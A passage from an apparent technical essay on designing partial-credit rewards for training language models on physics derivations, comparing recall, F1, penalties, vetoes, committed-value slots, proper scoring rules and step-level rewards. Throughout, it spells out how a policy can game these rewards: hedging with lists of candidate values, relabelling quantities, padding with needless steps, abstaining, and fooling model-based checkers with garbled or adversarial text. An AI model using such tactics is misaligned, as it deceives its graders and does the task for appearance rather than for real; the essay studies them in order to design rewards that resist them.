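That example favors the list, because it gives the policy the right three candidates even for the last step. In the earlier example, where the choices multiply from step to step, a list of all 39 candidates for the first three quantities scores 0.6 under recall. Under F1, a policy that doesn't know which formula applies scores highest, at 0.25, by listing only the three values for the normal force. Adding the nine candidates for friction would lower this to 0.24. F1 therefore discourages most of the list, but the three remaining values still score higher than an honest attempt by the same policy, with one formula per step, which would average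 only 0.10.

A more accurate policy has no such incentive. If it gets each step right with probability 0.8, an honest attempt has an expected F1 of 0.54 and the cut-off is 0.27. Any rival value for the normal force has at most a 0.2 probability of being right, so it isn't worth stating.

A designer can raise the cut-off by giving precision more weight. In the family of scores that Ye and colleagues analyse, a parameter β sets the balance, from pure precision at β = 0 towards pure recall as β grows. By the same derivation as before, the cut-off is the score divided by 1 + β², so at β = 1/2 it is 80% of the score instead of half. Even then, the policy with three equally likely candidates for each result scores higher by listing all 15 (0.38) than by picking one for each (0.33). Only pure precision makes the two equal, but it would also give full marks to an output that states only one safe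 result.

### Dividing by the number of claims

Multiplying recall by the count factor that worked in object detection gives

reward = a / max(n, m)

*VideoSeg-R1* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to train a model that locates objects in video. An algorithm first pairs predictions with true objects one to one, choosing the pairing with the best total. Each match then adds 1/max(N, K), where N is the number of true objects and K is the number of predictions.

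One-to-one pairing fixes two flaws in the matchers described earlier. The single number 3.3 can no longer earn credit for both friction and acceleration, and repeating a matching point no longer raises the score. In the earlier critique example, three extra copies of the matching point lower the score from 1/4 to 1/7.

Wrong guesses don't lower the reward as long as the model makes no more than n claims. Beyond n, another claim raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to be correct than the claims already made are on average. A policy that states its most likely candidates first therefore gains nothing by making more than n claims.

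This factor limits how many claims a policy makes but not how it distributes them among the steps. If a policy can make five claims without penalty and doesn't know which formulas apply, it does best to make three about the normal force and two about friction. Its expected score is then 0.24, compared with 0.10 if it honestly made one claim for each of the five steps. The factor can also penalize thorough work. A correct solution that states seven results when the reference list has five gets 5/7, or 0.71.

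Xu and colleagues also penalize length. Each reasoning token over a budget of 96 to 256 tokens lowers a multiplier that starts at 1 by 0.002. On one test set, the average reasoning shortened from 82 tokens to 44 while the score for overlap with the true region rose from 65.1 to 69.8, so the surplus text was evidently not helping that model. The result may not carry over to physics, where a derivation can need thousands of tokens, because a length penalty applies to necessary working as well as to guesses.

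### Cancelling all credit after one error

The harshest price is a veto, under which a single wrong claim reduces the reward to zero. If a policy has stated m results, one more success would raise the reward from m/n to (m + 1)/n, but a mistake would lose everything. Stating it pays only if the chance of being right, given that the earlier results are right, exceeds

m / (m + 1)

Stating the first claim risks nothing, but the second is worth adding only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct, and the fifth only if it is more than 80% likely. A policy that gets each step right with probability 0.7 maximizes its expected reward, at 0.21, by stopping after three of the five steps. Stating all five would reduce the expected reward to 0.17.

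A veto gives a long list of candidates no reward, but it also removes the partial credit that the reward was meant to provide. An output with three correct results and two wrong ones scores zero. On the 20-step problem from earlier, a policy that states every result and has a success rate of 0.8 per step would earn a reward about 1% of the time, the same as with an outcome reward.

A veto also magnifies mistakes by the checker. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, about a third of correct solutions with 20 claims lose all their credit. With a fixed penalty of 1 per rejected claim, correct solutions lose only 4% of their credit on average.

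*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Another model writes a checklist for each question, including some "pitfalls", or common mistakes and hallucinations to avoid. If the judge confirms that an answer contains a pitfall, the answer loses its credit for both the final result and the checklist. A judge call that fails for technical reasons doesn't count as a violation.

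The model scored 66.25 with a reward based only on the answer, 67.74 with the checklist added as a single number, and 68.04 with each item credited separately. The gains are small, and these comparisons don't separate the veto's effect from that of the rest of the checklist.

For the incline problem, a pitfall might read "takes the normal force to be the full weight, 19.6 N". This would catch the 15-item list, which includes that value, but not a list of wrong values that the checklist's writer did not anticipate.

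### Six outputs compared

The table gives scores for six outputs for the incline problem. The energy solution is the correct alternative described earlier. It finds three of the reference values and three energies that are not on the list. The partial solution gets the first three values right and the last two wrong. All the formulas count a surplus claim as a miss, even if it is true, and scores under the fixed penalties have no minimum.

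| Output | Recall | F1 | Count factor | c = 1/2 | c = 1 | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Energy solution | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial solution | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| List of 15 candidates | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Solution with one early mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| No claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

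Every penalty breaks the tie between the list and the correct solution, but none does much to help the coherent solution with one early mistake. That solution scores below the list under F1 and under the count factor. With a penalty of c, the list earns 1 − 2c and the coherent solution earns −c, so the coherent solution scores lower at c = 1/2, ties at c = 1, and scores higher only when c is greater than 1, where both score far below an empty output. Five of its values don't match the reference, and no penalty on misses can show that four of the steps were sound. Detecting that would require follow-through credit or some other check on how the values depend on each other.

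Lowering a list's score may not change the update. In a group with one list and seven attempts that score 0, F1 cuts the list's reward from 1.0 to 0.5, but its advantage stays at +2.65. If a correct solution replaces one of the seven, it gets an advantage of +2.33 and the list still gets +0.90. Under F1, the update discourages this list only when the group's average reward is above 0.5. At c = 1, the list and the seven failed attempts all score −1, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

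### Correct results that are not on the list

The energy solution contains no errors, yet its F1 score is only 0.05 higher than that of the list of guesses, and at c = 1 it scores no better than an empty output. A policy trained this way would learn to follow the reference solution's route even when another route is easier, and to leave out useful intermediate values that the reference solution skips.

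Exam boards avoid most of this by separating false responses from irrelevant ones. AQA does not penalize a neutral response. A candidate asked for the pH of an acidic solution gets the mark for "red, 5", because red is neutral, but gets nothing for "green, 5". For longer answers, AQA's examiners must credit valid points that the mark scheme does not list. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* uses "NOT" for an incorrect answer that cancels a correct one and "IGNORE" for an incorrect answer that the examiner can disregard.

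WJEC's *Understanding assessment instructions (rubric)* instead bases the penalty on how easy the answers are to guess. When there are few possible answers, the board deducts a mark for every response beyond the number requested, even a correct one. A candidate asked for three prime numbers below 10 who gives all four earns four marks and loses one for the extra response, leaving three. When there are many possible answers, WJEC marks the correct ones up to the maximum and deducts nothing for the rest.

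The first half of WJEC's rule would suit sub-results such as signs and directions, where listing both options is certain to include the right one. The second half is riskier to apply to a language model than to an exam candidate, who has limited time to write down guesses. A model can produce several hundred numbers in one output, enough to cover the plausible range even at a 1% tolerance.

Like AQA, a training reward could deduct points only for false claims. The energy solution would then keep its 0.6 at any value of c, and the 15-item list would still lose points for its ten wrong values. This requires a checker that can judge any claim about the problem, whereas a matcher only compares claims with a list. A pitfall checklist is an easier substitute because it lists the likely errors in advance. Tian and colleagues also tell the model writing their checklists that the reference answer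 is "not necessarily exhaustive".

Penalizing only false claims deters hedging and wrong guesses, but not the listing of true quantities. If the policy relabels its three values for the normal force as the weight and its two components, all three claims become true and the penalty disappears, yet 17.0 N still earns credit. A designer could add a smaller penalty for true results that are not on the matcher's list, but this would again penalize alternative routes to some degree.

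### Policies that learn to state little

When wrong claims are penalized, a policy can also improve its score by making fewer claims. Suppose that early in training one claim in five is right and c = 1. A genuine attempt with five claims then averages −0.6, while an output with no claims scores 0. If seven outputs in a group score −0.6 and the eighth stops after restating the problem, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. If this continues until no output makes any claims, all the rewards are equal and training on that problem stalls, which partial credit was supposed to prevent.

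People under-report for a different reason, which is risk aversion. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) reviews research that found risk-averse students leave questions blank even when a guess would raise their expected score. One cited study found that negative marking disadvantages these students, mainly those with little knowledge. The study still argued for a higher penalty, on the grounds that the gain in accuracy was worth it. Another found that women taking Finnish university entrance exams skipped more questions than was optimal.

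A policy trained on expected reward has no built-in risk aversion, so these findings do not transfer directly. The closer parallel is how well examinees judge their own knowledge. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that abler examinees did this better and so could benefit more from scoring methods that reward partial knowledge. All the thresholds above assume that the policy accurately estimates how likely its claims are to match. A weak policy's estimates may also be wrong, in which case it will withhold some good claims and state some bad ones.

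Elimination testing, which goes back to work by the psychologist Clyde Coombs in the 1950s, gives candidates something between a guess and a blank. They cross out the options they believe are wrong. In the version that Vanderoost and colleagues tested, a candidate who correctly crosses out x of the n − 1 wrong options earns

x / ((n − x)(n − 1))

and one who crosses out the right answer loses 1/(n − 1). With five options, a candidate who narrows the choice to two gets 3/8 of a mark. Guessing between those two under negative marking would also earn 3/8 on average. The candidate gains nothing by guessing and loses nothing by admitting doubt.

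Vanderoost and colleagues compared elimination testing with negative marking in real exams taken by 683 medical students in two courses. Each year group took one course's exam with elimination testing and the other's with negative marking. In one course, 71% and 82% of students left at least one blank under negative marking in the two sittings, against 50% and 32% under elimination testing. The other course showed a smaller drop. Average scores did not differ significantly after adjustment for ability and other factors. Students were not assigned at random.

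A reward could use this formula directly for a sub-result with a few known options. With three candidates for the normal force, a policy that ruled out one wrong candidate would get 1/4, and a policy that listed all three would get nothing. But most physical quantities don't have a fixed set of options, and a policy that supplied its own could add absurd ones just to rule them out.

Another way to keep a weak policy making claims is to introduce the penalty late. Training would start with plain recall as the reward and raise the penalty, c, as the policy improves. Honest attempts score better on average than making no claims only if c stays below h/(1 − h), where h is the share of the policy's claims that currently match. The limit is 0.25 when one claim in five is right and 1 when half are. The policy may learn to list candidates before the penalty is introduced, but training can start to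 undo this afterward because outputs with fewer misses will score higher than others with the same matches.

F1 makes a similar adjustment automatically. When an output has as many claims as there are references, the cut-off is h/2. At h = 0.2 the cut-off is 0.1, which is low enough that honest attempts still raise the expected score, but so does a second or third candidate for an early step in many cases.

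*To Guess or Not to Guess* ends by recommending number-right scoring, which counts correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, because it discourages omissions and does not depend on how well people judge their own uncertainty. Plain recall follows the same rule. The rule works for an ordinary multiple-choice test because the test accepts only one answer per question, but a reward that searches free text has no such limit.

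## Several values for one quantity, and the demand for a single committed value

A reward for sub-results can grade one committed value for each quantity, just as a multiple-choice test accepts one answer per question. The model could still write several values, but it would have to declare one as its answer to earn credit. The hard part is identifying that value in free text without penalizing a model that notices and corrects a mistake.

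### What counts as a hedge

An output hedges on a quantity if it contains two or more incompatible values for that quantity that it never rejects or replaces. Values belong to the same quantity only if they describe the same object under the same conditions, so the block's acceleration on the slope and its acceleration on the floor are separate quantities. Two values are incompatible if the matcher could not accept both for the same reference value, so 0.358 m and 35.8 cm are compatible if the matcher converts units. A range counts as every value inside it.

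The table applies this definition to the incline problem with a tolerance of 1%. Without friction, the block's acceleration would be 4.90 m/s².

| Statement in the output | Hedge? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "3.20 or 4.90 m/s²" | Yes | Both values stand, and at most one can be right |
| "3.20 m/s² with friction, 4.90 m/s² without" | No | The conditions differ, so these are two quantities |
| "3.20 ± 0.02 m/s²" | No | The whole range lies within the tolerance |
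| "Between 3 and 5 m/s²" | Yes | The range contains many incompatible values |
| "Friction points up the slope if the block slides down, and down the slope if it slides up" | Yes | The problem says which way the block slides |
| "0.358 m from forces, and 0.358 m from energy" | No | Two methods give one value |
| "19.6 N; no, the surface is tilted, so 17.0 N" | No | The second value replaces the first |
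| "3.20 m/s² (70%) or 4.90 m/s² (30%)" | Yes | Both values stand, although the output ranks them |

The statement about friction is a hedge only because the problem determines the direction. If it did not, the answer should include both cases. Other questions ask for several values or a range. A ball thrown upwards passes a given height twice, so the right answer to "at what times?" is a pair. The block would stay at rest with any friction coefficient of at least 0.577, so the right answer there is a range. In such cases the policy commits to one pair or one range.

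The statement with percentages is the most debatable. It gives a reader more information than "3.20 m/s²" alone, and it may be honest. It still counts as a hedge because a matcher that accepts any stated value would give credit for either number, whatever the reason for including both.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has a workable rule for this case. The benchmark has 1,000 short factual questions, and a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one as the more likely, and the grader then marks that one. Under this rule, a reply that gives 3.20 m/s² a 70% chance and another value 30% commits to 3.20 m/s², but a reply that splits them 50/50 doesn't commit to either. A list without a commitment counts as not attempted, so listing guesses brings no benefit. "More than 50k"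 also counts as not attempted when the reference is 120,000, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the answer.

### Any right value or the committed value

Suppose a policy has three candidate values for a quantity, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ of being correct. If it states all three and the reward accepts any of them, its expected credit is p₁ + p₂ + p₃. If the reward grades only a single committed value, its expected credit is at most p₁. Hedging therefore adds p₂ + p₃ compared with committing to the most likely value. If the three values are equally likely and one must be right, hedging triples the expected credit from 1/3 to 1. If one value already has an 80% probability, hedging adds at most 0.2.

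If the policy behind the earlier list of 39 candidates had to commit to one value per quantity, it would average 0.10 instead of the 0.6 that the list earned under recall. Requiring one value also doesn't discourage answering, as penalties can, because a wrong value scores the same as a blank.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) measured a similar gap in an image task in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, to draw a box around an object described in words. The model then saw its box drawn on the picture and revised it twice, producing three boxes. The table gives the share of 505 test pictures on which the scored box overlapped the true one by at least half.

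| Box scored | After supervised training | After further training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| The one the model was most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best of three | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Before this training, the model scored 79.6% with a single box. The revision process appears to add 2.4 points when it is scored by its best box, but nobody can select that box without knowing the true one. A user who receives the last box would be better off if the model had never revised. An earlier version of the paper reported only the best-of-three scores and concluded that revision helped. Both versions used the same boxes, so the conclusion reversed only because the scoring rule changed.

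For the untrained model in the same loop, Tripathy and Krishnan report 48.7% for the best box and 17.0% for the last. The 48.7% is odd because a best-of-three score cannot be lower than the first box's score. Either the first boxes were much worse in the loop than in a single answer, or 48.7% is the score for only the last readable box, as the paper also labels it.

The training reward scored the last box, with a small bonus for readable boxes. GRPO raised the last-box score by 9.9 points and left the best-of-three score unchanged. This fits the idea that rewarding a committed value teaches a model to keep a good value when it has one, although here the model did so mainly by changing its boxes less. The result applies to physics only by analogy. Tripathy and Krishnan also did not train a model on the best of three boxes, which would have been equivalent to rewarding any right value.

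### Named slots

The table shows how several ways of finding the committed value in an output would mark the normal force, whose reference value is 17.0 N. The last column assumes that the policy copies the value it has settled on into a slot, or copies the whole list if it hasn't settled on one.

| Output | Any value | First value | Last value | All must agree | One slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
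| "17.0" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "19.6 or 17.0 or 9.8" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "9.8 or 19.6 or 17.0" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "19.6; no, 17.0" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "17.0; no, 19.6" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With named slots, the prompt provides one labelled field per quantity and the parser reads nothing else. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dated numbers in Norwegian law, uses a single slot. Its scorer finds the last line labelled as the answer, removes any text in brackets and requires exactly one number. An answer with two numbers is "uninterpretable" and lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds a rule for questions about financial reports that supporting text may clarify an answer but cannot substitute for an incorrect one. Under that rule, a model that put 19.6 N in the slot for the incline problem would get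 no credit for writing 17.0 N in its working.

Slots prevent plain hedging only if the parser checks their contents. A matcher that searches a slot for the reference value would accept "19.6 or 17.0 or 9.8", just as it would in free text. A language model used as the matcher might accept "more than 3 m/s²" because 3.20 is more than 3. If the policy can name its own slots, it can enter 17.0 N as the "normal force", 19.6 N as the "reaction of the slope" and 9.8 N as the "contact force".

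A fixed set of slots prevents renaming but reveals part of the solution. Slots for acceleration and speed indicate that the policy should use forces instead of energy, and a policy trained with such hints may do worse without them. Each slot also needs its own mark. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which checks answers to science questions, treats a multi-part answer as incorrect unless every part matches. Applying that rule to all five sub-results together would remove partial credit.

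Strict parsing also rejects some correct work. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested programs that check mathematical answers using fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format. For example, such rules can fail to recognize "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal. If a parser rejected correct values at this rate, independently in each of five slots, only 47% of perfect solutions would get full marks.

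A language model used as a checker can read answers more flexibly, but a policy can learn to fool it. Huang and colleagues found that the checker they trained was more accurate on fixed examples than off-the-shelf models, but easier to exploit during training. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text fooled most of the model-based checkers.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combine the two approaches for questions about images. A language model extracts one value for each criterion, and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model is not given the target, which matters for hedging because a model given the target 17.0 can easily pick it out of "19.6, 17.0, 9.8".

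The test used 1,000 deliberately bad responses. A quarter of them discussed the problem without giving a final answer, although the right value could appear several times. The system gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of these. The rate rose to 15.7% when the extracting model could see everything, including the target, and to 15.1% when a model, rather than a program, did the comparing.

Another quarter were adversarial responses. Some replaced the answer with jargon, while others gave an elaborate expression and asserted that it simplified to the right result. These responses got undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, so a policy may not need to state any value to earn credit. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed between 94.6% and 95.3% in every version of the system, so a test on those alone would have missed most of the difference.

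### The first value or the last

A first-value rule scores only the first value that the output gives for each quantity, so adding alternatives afterwards earns no credit. But the rule also penalizes self-correction. An output that gives 19.6 N and then changes it to 17.0 N to account for the slope gets no credit, while one that starts with 17.0 N and wrongly changes it to 19.6 N gets full credit. Training would therefore discourage visible corrections. The policy could also avoid the rule by giving its first attempt another name, such as "rough load".

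In the image task, a first-value rule would have worked well, because the first box was already the best in 76% of cases after supervised training and in 90% after GRPO. The rule may not work as well in physics. The revised boxes drew on no new information, whereas checking units or a limiting case can expose a mistake in a derivation.

Several answer checkers use the last value instead. Example code from NVIDIA compares only the last boxed expression with the expected answer. If the last box has no closing bracket, the output scores zero even if an earlier box was right. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, instructs a model to extract the final boxed expression when there are several. But its evaluation code does this only as a fallback, after another model has tried to judge whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, so the first stage could still accept an answer with several values.

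Math-Verify, a widely used program for checking mathematical answers, also gives priority to later values. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, if there are multiple matches, "those appearing last are chosen first". This only sets an order, so a designer should check whether the program goes on to compare earlier matches after a later one fails. If it does, it accepts a response in which any of the matches is correct.

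A last-value rule makes hedging pointless, because the policy would still have to pick the best candidate to put last. It also lets the model correct an earlier value without penalty. However, it doesn't penalise any earlier values, even very bad ones. In an early attempt, Tripathy and Krishnan gave their model supervised examples that began with a randomly shifted copy of the true box and moved towards the right position. During GRPO training, the model then imitated those examples by producing poor first boxes. This stopped when the examples began with the model's own mistakes instead. The reward did not cause the behaviour, but it did almost nothing to discourage it. Extra credit for improvement would make it worse, because a poor first value leaves more room to improve.

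A simple parser that takes the last value also fails when a model withdraws an answer without replacing it. If an output ends with "17.0 N, but that cannot be right", the parser still returns 17.0. *SCI-Verifier* classifies an answer that the response later negates as a refusal, which gets no credit, but the checker has to understand the sentence to do this.

### Requiring all values to agree

A stricter parser collects every value given for a quantity and gives credit only if all of them match, as in exams where a wrong answer cancels a right one. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a similar grader prompt, which permits hedging and guessing only if the reply includes the full target and "contains no incorrect information or contradictions". A reply that considers a wrong candidate before settling on the right one might fail this test. Haas and colleagues'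 grader would accept it because it commits to the right value at the end.

Applying an all-must-agree rule to the whole text of a long derivation would penalize exploratory reasoning more than any of the other rules, because a model that corrects 19.6 N to 17.0 N gets no credit. Applying the rule only to a final answer section avoids most of this harm. Alternatively, a model could identify withdrawn values and remove them before the comparison, but its mistakes can deny credit to an honest output or give credit to a hedge.

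Relabelling 19.6 N as the weight also defeats this rule, because the parser then finds only one value for the normal force. Catching contradictions between different quantities requires a separate check of how the results depend on each other.

### Values fixed before feedback

In some training setups, the policy can run a program, query a simulator or receive a checker's response before it finishes. It could then state 19.6 N, find that this doesn't match the simulation, and try 9.8 N and 17.0 N in turn. To prevent this, the training system can record the committed value before any feedback arrives and grade only that value.

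This rule still needs a limit of one value per slot, or the policy could enter all three values at once. The policy might also get the feedback early by asking about the same quantity under another name. More importantly, the rule doesn't account for legitimate uses of feedback, such as when a scientist revises a value after a simulation, which usually improves it. One compromise is to record a value before and after the feedback and grade the two separately, the first for prediction and the second for how well the policy uses evidence.

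Tripathy and Krishnan tested how much their model relied on feedback by drawing the true box on the picture before a revision. After supervised training, average overlap with the true box was 0.64 when the model saw the true box and 0.63 when it saw its own. After GRPO, the figures were 0.68 and 0.67. The model hardly used the answer even when it was visible. A policy trained with a simulator that reveals whether each guess is right would have a much stronger incentive to use that feedback.

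### Bonuses for a second solution path

Demanding one value might seem to conflict with rewarding alternative solutions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train mathematics models using checklists of expected steps, common mistakes, and bonuses for optional behaviour such as alternative solution paths and cross-checks. Before the training method normalizes the scores, the expected steps share a total reward of 0.8 and the bonuses share 1.0, so if a checklist has only one bonus item, that item is worth more than all the expected steps together.

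A bonus for a real cross-check is compatible with requiring a single committed value, because giving two methods that agree isn't hedging. However, the judge is instructed to check only whether the output used the approach. On the incline problem, an output could give a compression of 0.358 m from forces and then 0.443 m from an energy calculation that omits friction. It would still receive a bonus for using energy, although the disagreement should have prompted a search for the mistake. If any correct value also received credit, the output would get credit for 0.358 m as well.

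A safer bonus would require the second calculation to reach the committed value. A policy could still fake agreement by adjusting that calculation, so the judge would need to check the steps as well as the result.

The conflict may be smaller in practice. One sample bonus item rewards finding an expression directly, without solving for each unknown, which is a shorter solution rather than an additional one. Bonuses made up about 10% of the 51,583 checklist items that Xie and colleagues reviewed. In a sample of 100 outputs, correct solutions satisfied 12.5% of the bonus items and incorrect ones satisfied none. Training with bonus items alone gave an average score of 70.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 71.4 for expected steps alone and 72.5 for all three types together, but neither these scores nor the earlier percentages measure hedging.

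Xie and colleagues report a related problem they call self-correction looping. They argue that a single checklist score for the whole output, as in Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, rewards visible effort such as rechecking. An output counts as looping if it has more than 20 self-correction phrases, goes back to step 1, repeats a step heading or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, 48.1% of outputs looped after training with whole-output scores and 26.5% after training with step-wise scores.

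The untrained model looped more often, at 56.8%, so these rates do not show that checklist rewards caused the looping. The number of self-correction phrases is better evidence, because it rose from an average of 0.9 per output to 25.4 with whole-output scores and 14.8 with step-wise scores. Xie and colleagues give no matching figure for a model trained only on final answers, so part of the rise may come from reinforcement learning in general.

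Looping differs from hedging because each new value replaces the previous one, but it can still leave an output without a committed value. In one example, a model trained with whole-output scores used 34 revision phrases over 30,922 characters and ran out of space before it gave an answer.

In the step-wise method, the update normalizes the checklist score separately and adds it to the advantage from the final answer. Satisfying a bonus item therefore makes the text of that step more likely, so Xie and colleagues go too far when they claim that separate normalization stops any output from inflating its overall advantage by gaming the checklist. Merging the two scores lowered the average result only slightly, from 72.5 to 72.1.

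### Reporting confidence separately

The main objection to a single committed value is that it hides uncertainty. A policy that assigns 3.20 m/s² a 40% probability would enter the same number and get the same reward as one that assigns it 100%. Wrong values also carry no penalty, so training encourages the policy to fill every slot, and a reader cannot tell which entries are guesses.

A commitment rule can allow expressions of doubt. Haas and colleagues' grader accepts "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as a correct answer about Barack Obama's children. The reply expresses doubt but gives only one answer. However, if the reward doesn't depend on such remarks, it doesn't train the policy to make them accurate.

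A separate confidence field can provide that reason. Suppose the policy gives a value and a probability q that it is right, and let y be 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score charges (q − y)². If the value's true chance of being right is p, the expected charge is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q = p, so the policy does best by reporting its real confidence. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

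The confidence score cannot be the whole reward. A policy could enter an absurd normal force of a million newtons with a confidence of 0 and avoid any charge. The reward must therefore also pay for a correct value. If it pays 1 for this and gives the confidence charge a weight of w, an honest policy expects

p − w × p(1 − p)

As long as w is no more than 1, the expected reward rises with p, and the policy does best by committing to its most likely value. With w = 2, a value that has a 20% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, while the absurd value earns 0, so training would favour the absurd value over a reasonable attempt. With w = 1, the expected reward is p². Any value with some chance of being right earns more than a blank on average, so training still rewards a weak policy for trying.

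The policy could also divide its confidence among several values. One proper scoring rule gives a score of twice the probability placed on the right value, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. If 3.20 is right, "3.20 m/s² (70%) or 4.90 m/s² (30%)" scores 1.40 − 0.58 = 0.82. Three equally likely candidates score 0.33 if one is right, and a grid of 35 equally likely values scores only 0.03. The policy can therefore hedge honestly but gains little from a long list. The rule works less well for a quantity with few possible values. A policy that gives each direction of friction a probability of 50% scores 0.5 without doing any physics, so the designer should subtract the score of a uniform guess or require a single direction.

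Abstaining is a simpler way to express doubt. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for multiple-choice questions, includes a prompt with negative marking that lets a model answer "ABSTAIN" for zero points. *SimpleQA Verified* also penalizes abstentions less than wrong answers, but its score is a form of F1, so the earlier half-F1 rule applies. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, attempted 35.5% of the questions and scored 28.3. It would have raised its score by attempting any other question it had more than a 14% chance of getting right. The benchmark still rewards many doubtful guesses, and the score doesn't show how doubtful they were.

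Models may not report useful confidence unless they are trained to. When Tripathy and Krishnan asked their models whether each box was right, the correlation between confidence and overlap was only about 0.22, and average confidence was about 40% although most of the boxes were correct. This is a reason to score confidence during training rather than just add a field for it. These models had received no reward for accurate confidence, so the result does not show that such training would fail.

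GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorted the thresholds for fixed penalties, can also undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose eight outputs give the same value, which has a 70% chance of being right. Seven report a confidence of 70% and one reports 80%. After the division, the more confident output gains as much if the value is right as it loses if the value is wrong. Since the value is right more often than not, training pushes confidence up. The same happens at 90% or 95%, so the policy drifts towards certainty on any value that is right more than half the time. Removing the division restores the average push towards 70%.

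## Padding a derivation with correct but needless steps

A policy can give one correct value for every quantity and still raise its reward by adding correct steps that the solution doesn't need. Unlike enumeration, this padding adds only true statements, so a penalty on false claims has no effect.

Padding raises a model's reward mainly when every step of the output is scored, as with a process reward model. The training evidence comes from mathematics models with such rewards, so it applies only by analogy to grading against lists of reference sub-results.

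### Five steps written as fifteen

The table pads the incline solution without adding any physics.

| Original step | Padded version |
|---|---|
| Normal force | The slope is at 30°. The weight is 19.6 N. The normal force is 17.0 N. |
| Friction | The friction coefficient is 0.20. Friction is 3.39 N. That is 0.00339 kN. |
| Acceleration | The weight's component along the slope is 9.8 N. The net force is 6.41 N. The acceleration is 3.20 m/s². |
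| Speed | The block starts from rest. Its speed at the bottom is 5.66 m/s. That is 20.4 km/h. |
| Compression | The stiffness is 500 N/m. The compression is 0.358 m. That is 35.8 cm. |

Four of the ten additions restate the problem, three split a calculation into smaller parts, and three convert a result to other units. A judge that checks whether each step is true would approve all fifteen.

With the five-item reference list and plain recall, the padded and unpadded versions both score 1.0, so padding gains nothing. Under F1, the padded version scores 0.5, the same as the earlier list of 15 guesses. A penalty for extra claims therefore discourages padding, but it lowers the score of a correct, wordy solution to that of guesswork.

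The reference list can also contain padding. Suppose the person compiling it copies all fifteen lines from a wordy textbook solution. A policy that restates the four given facts, then works out the weight and its component along the slope, matches six of the fifteen results and scores 0.4 before it has found the normal force.

### Sum, average and minimum

When a judge scores every step, the rule for combining the scores determines which kind of output gains from padding. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and gives each correct step 1 and each wrong step 0. The next table compares the correct solution with the partial solution from earlier, which gets three steps right and two wrong. Some outputs also contain ten easy facts: eight from the problem statement, plus the weight and its component along the slope. The last column subtracts 1 for each wrong step and adds nothing for correct ones.

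| Output | Sum | Average | Minimum | Charge for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, 5 steps | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct solution padded to 15 steps | 15 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct solution written as one step | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial solution, 5 steps | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −2 |
| Partial solution plus ten easy facts | 13 | 0.87 | 0 | −2 |
| Ten easy facts and no solution | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

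A sum pays for every additional step, so the padded partial solution scores 13 and the concise correct one scores 5.

When the score is an average over steps, adding correct steps dilutes the mistakes. If *a* of an output's *n* steps are correct, adding *t* correct steps changes its score from *a*/*n* to (*a* + *t*)/(*n* + *t*). This raises the score of any output that contains an error, as nearly every output does on a hard problem, but leaves a flawless solution's score unchanged. GRPO would strongly reinforce the one output that added the ten facts, as in the earlier groups where seven of eight outputs tied.

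Adding a correct step doesn't change the score under the minimum rule or the error penalty. But all four rules score the ten easy facts at least as high as the correct solution. A reward for steps therefore also needs a part that depends on solving the problem, such as credit for the final answer.

### Summed scores and the first remedies

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of padding in training. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, which predates GRPO and uses a second model to predict future reward. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model added up to 1 point for each step.

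On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model answered 24.9% correctly before training and 30.6% after training on final answers alone. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Outputs became much longer and contained many more steps.

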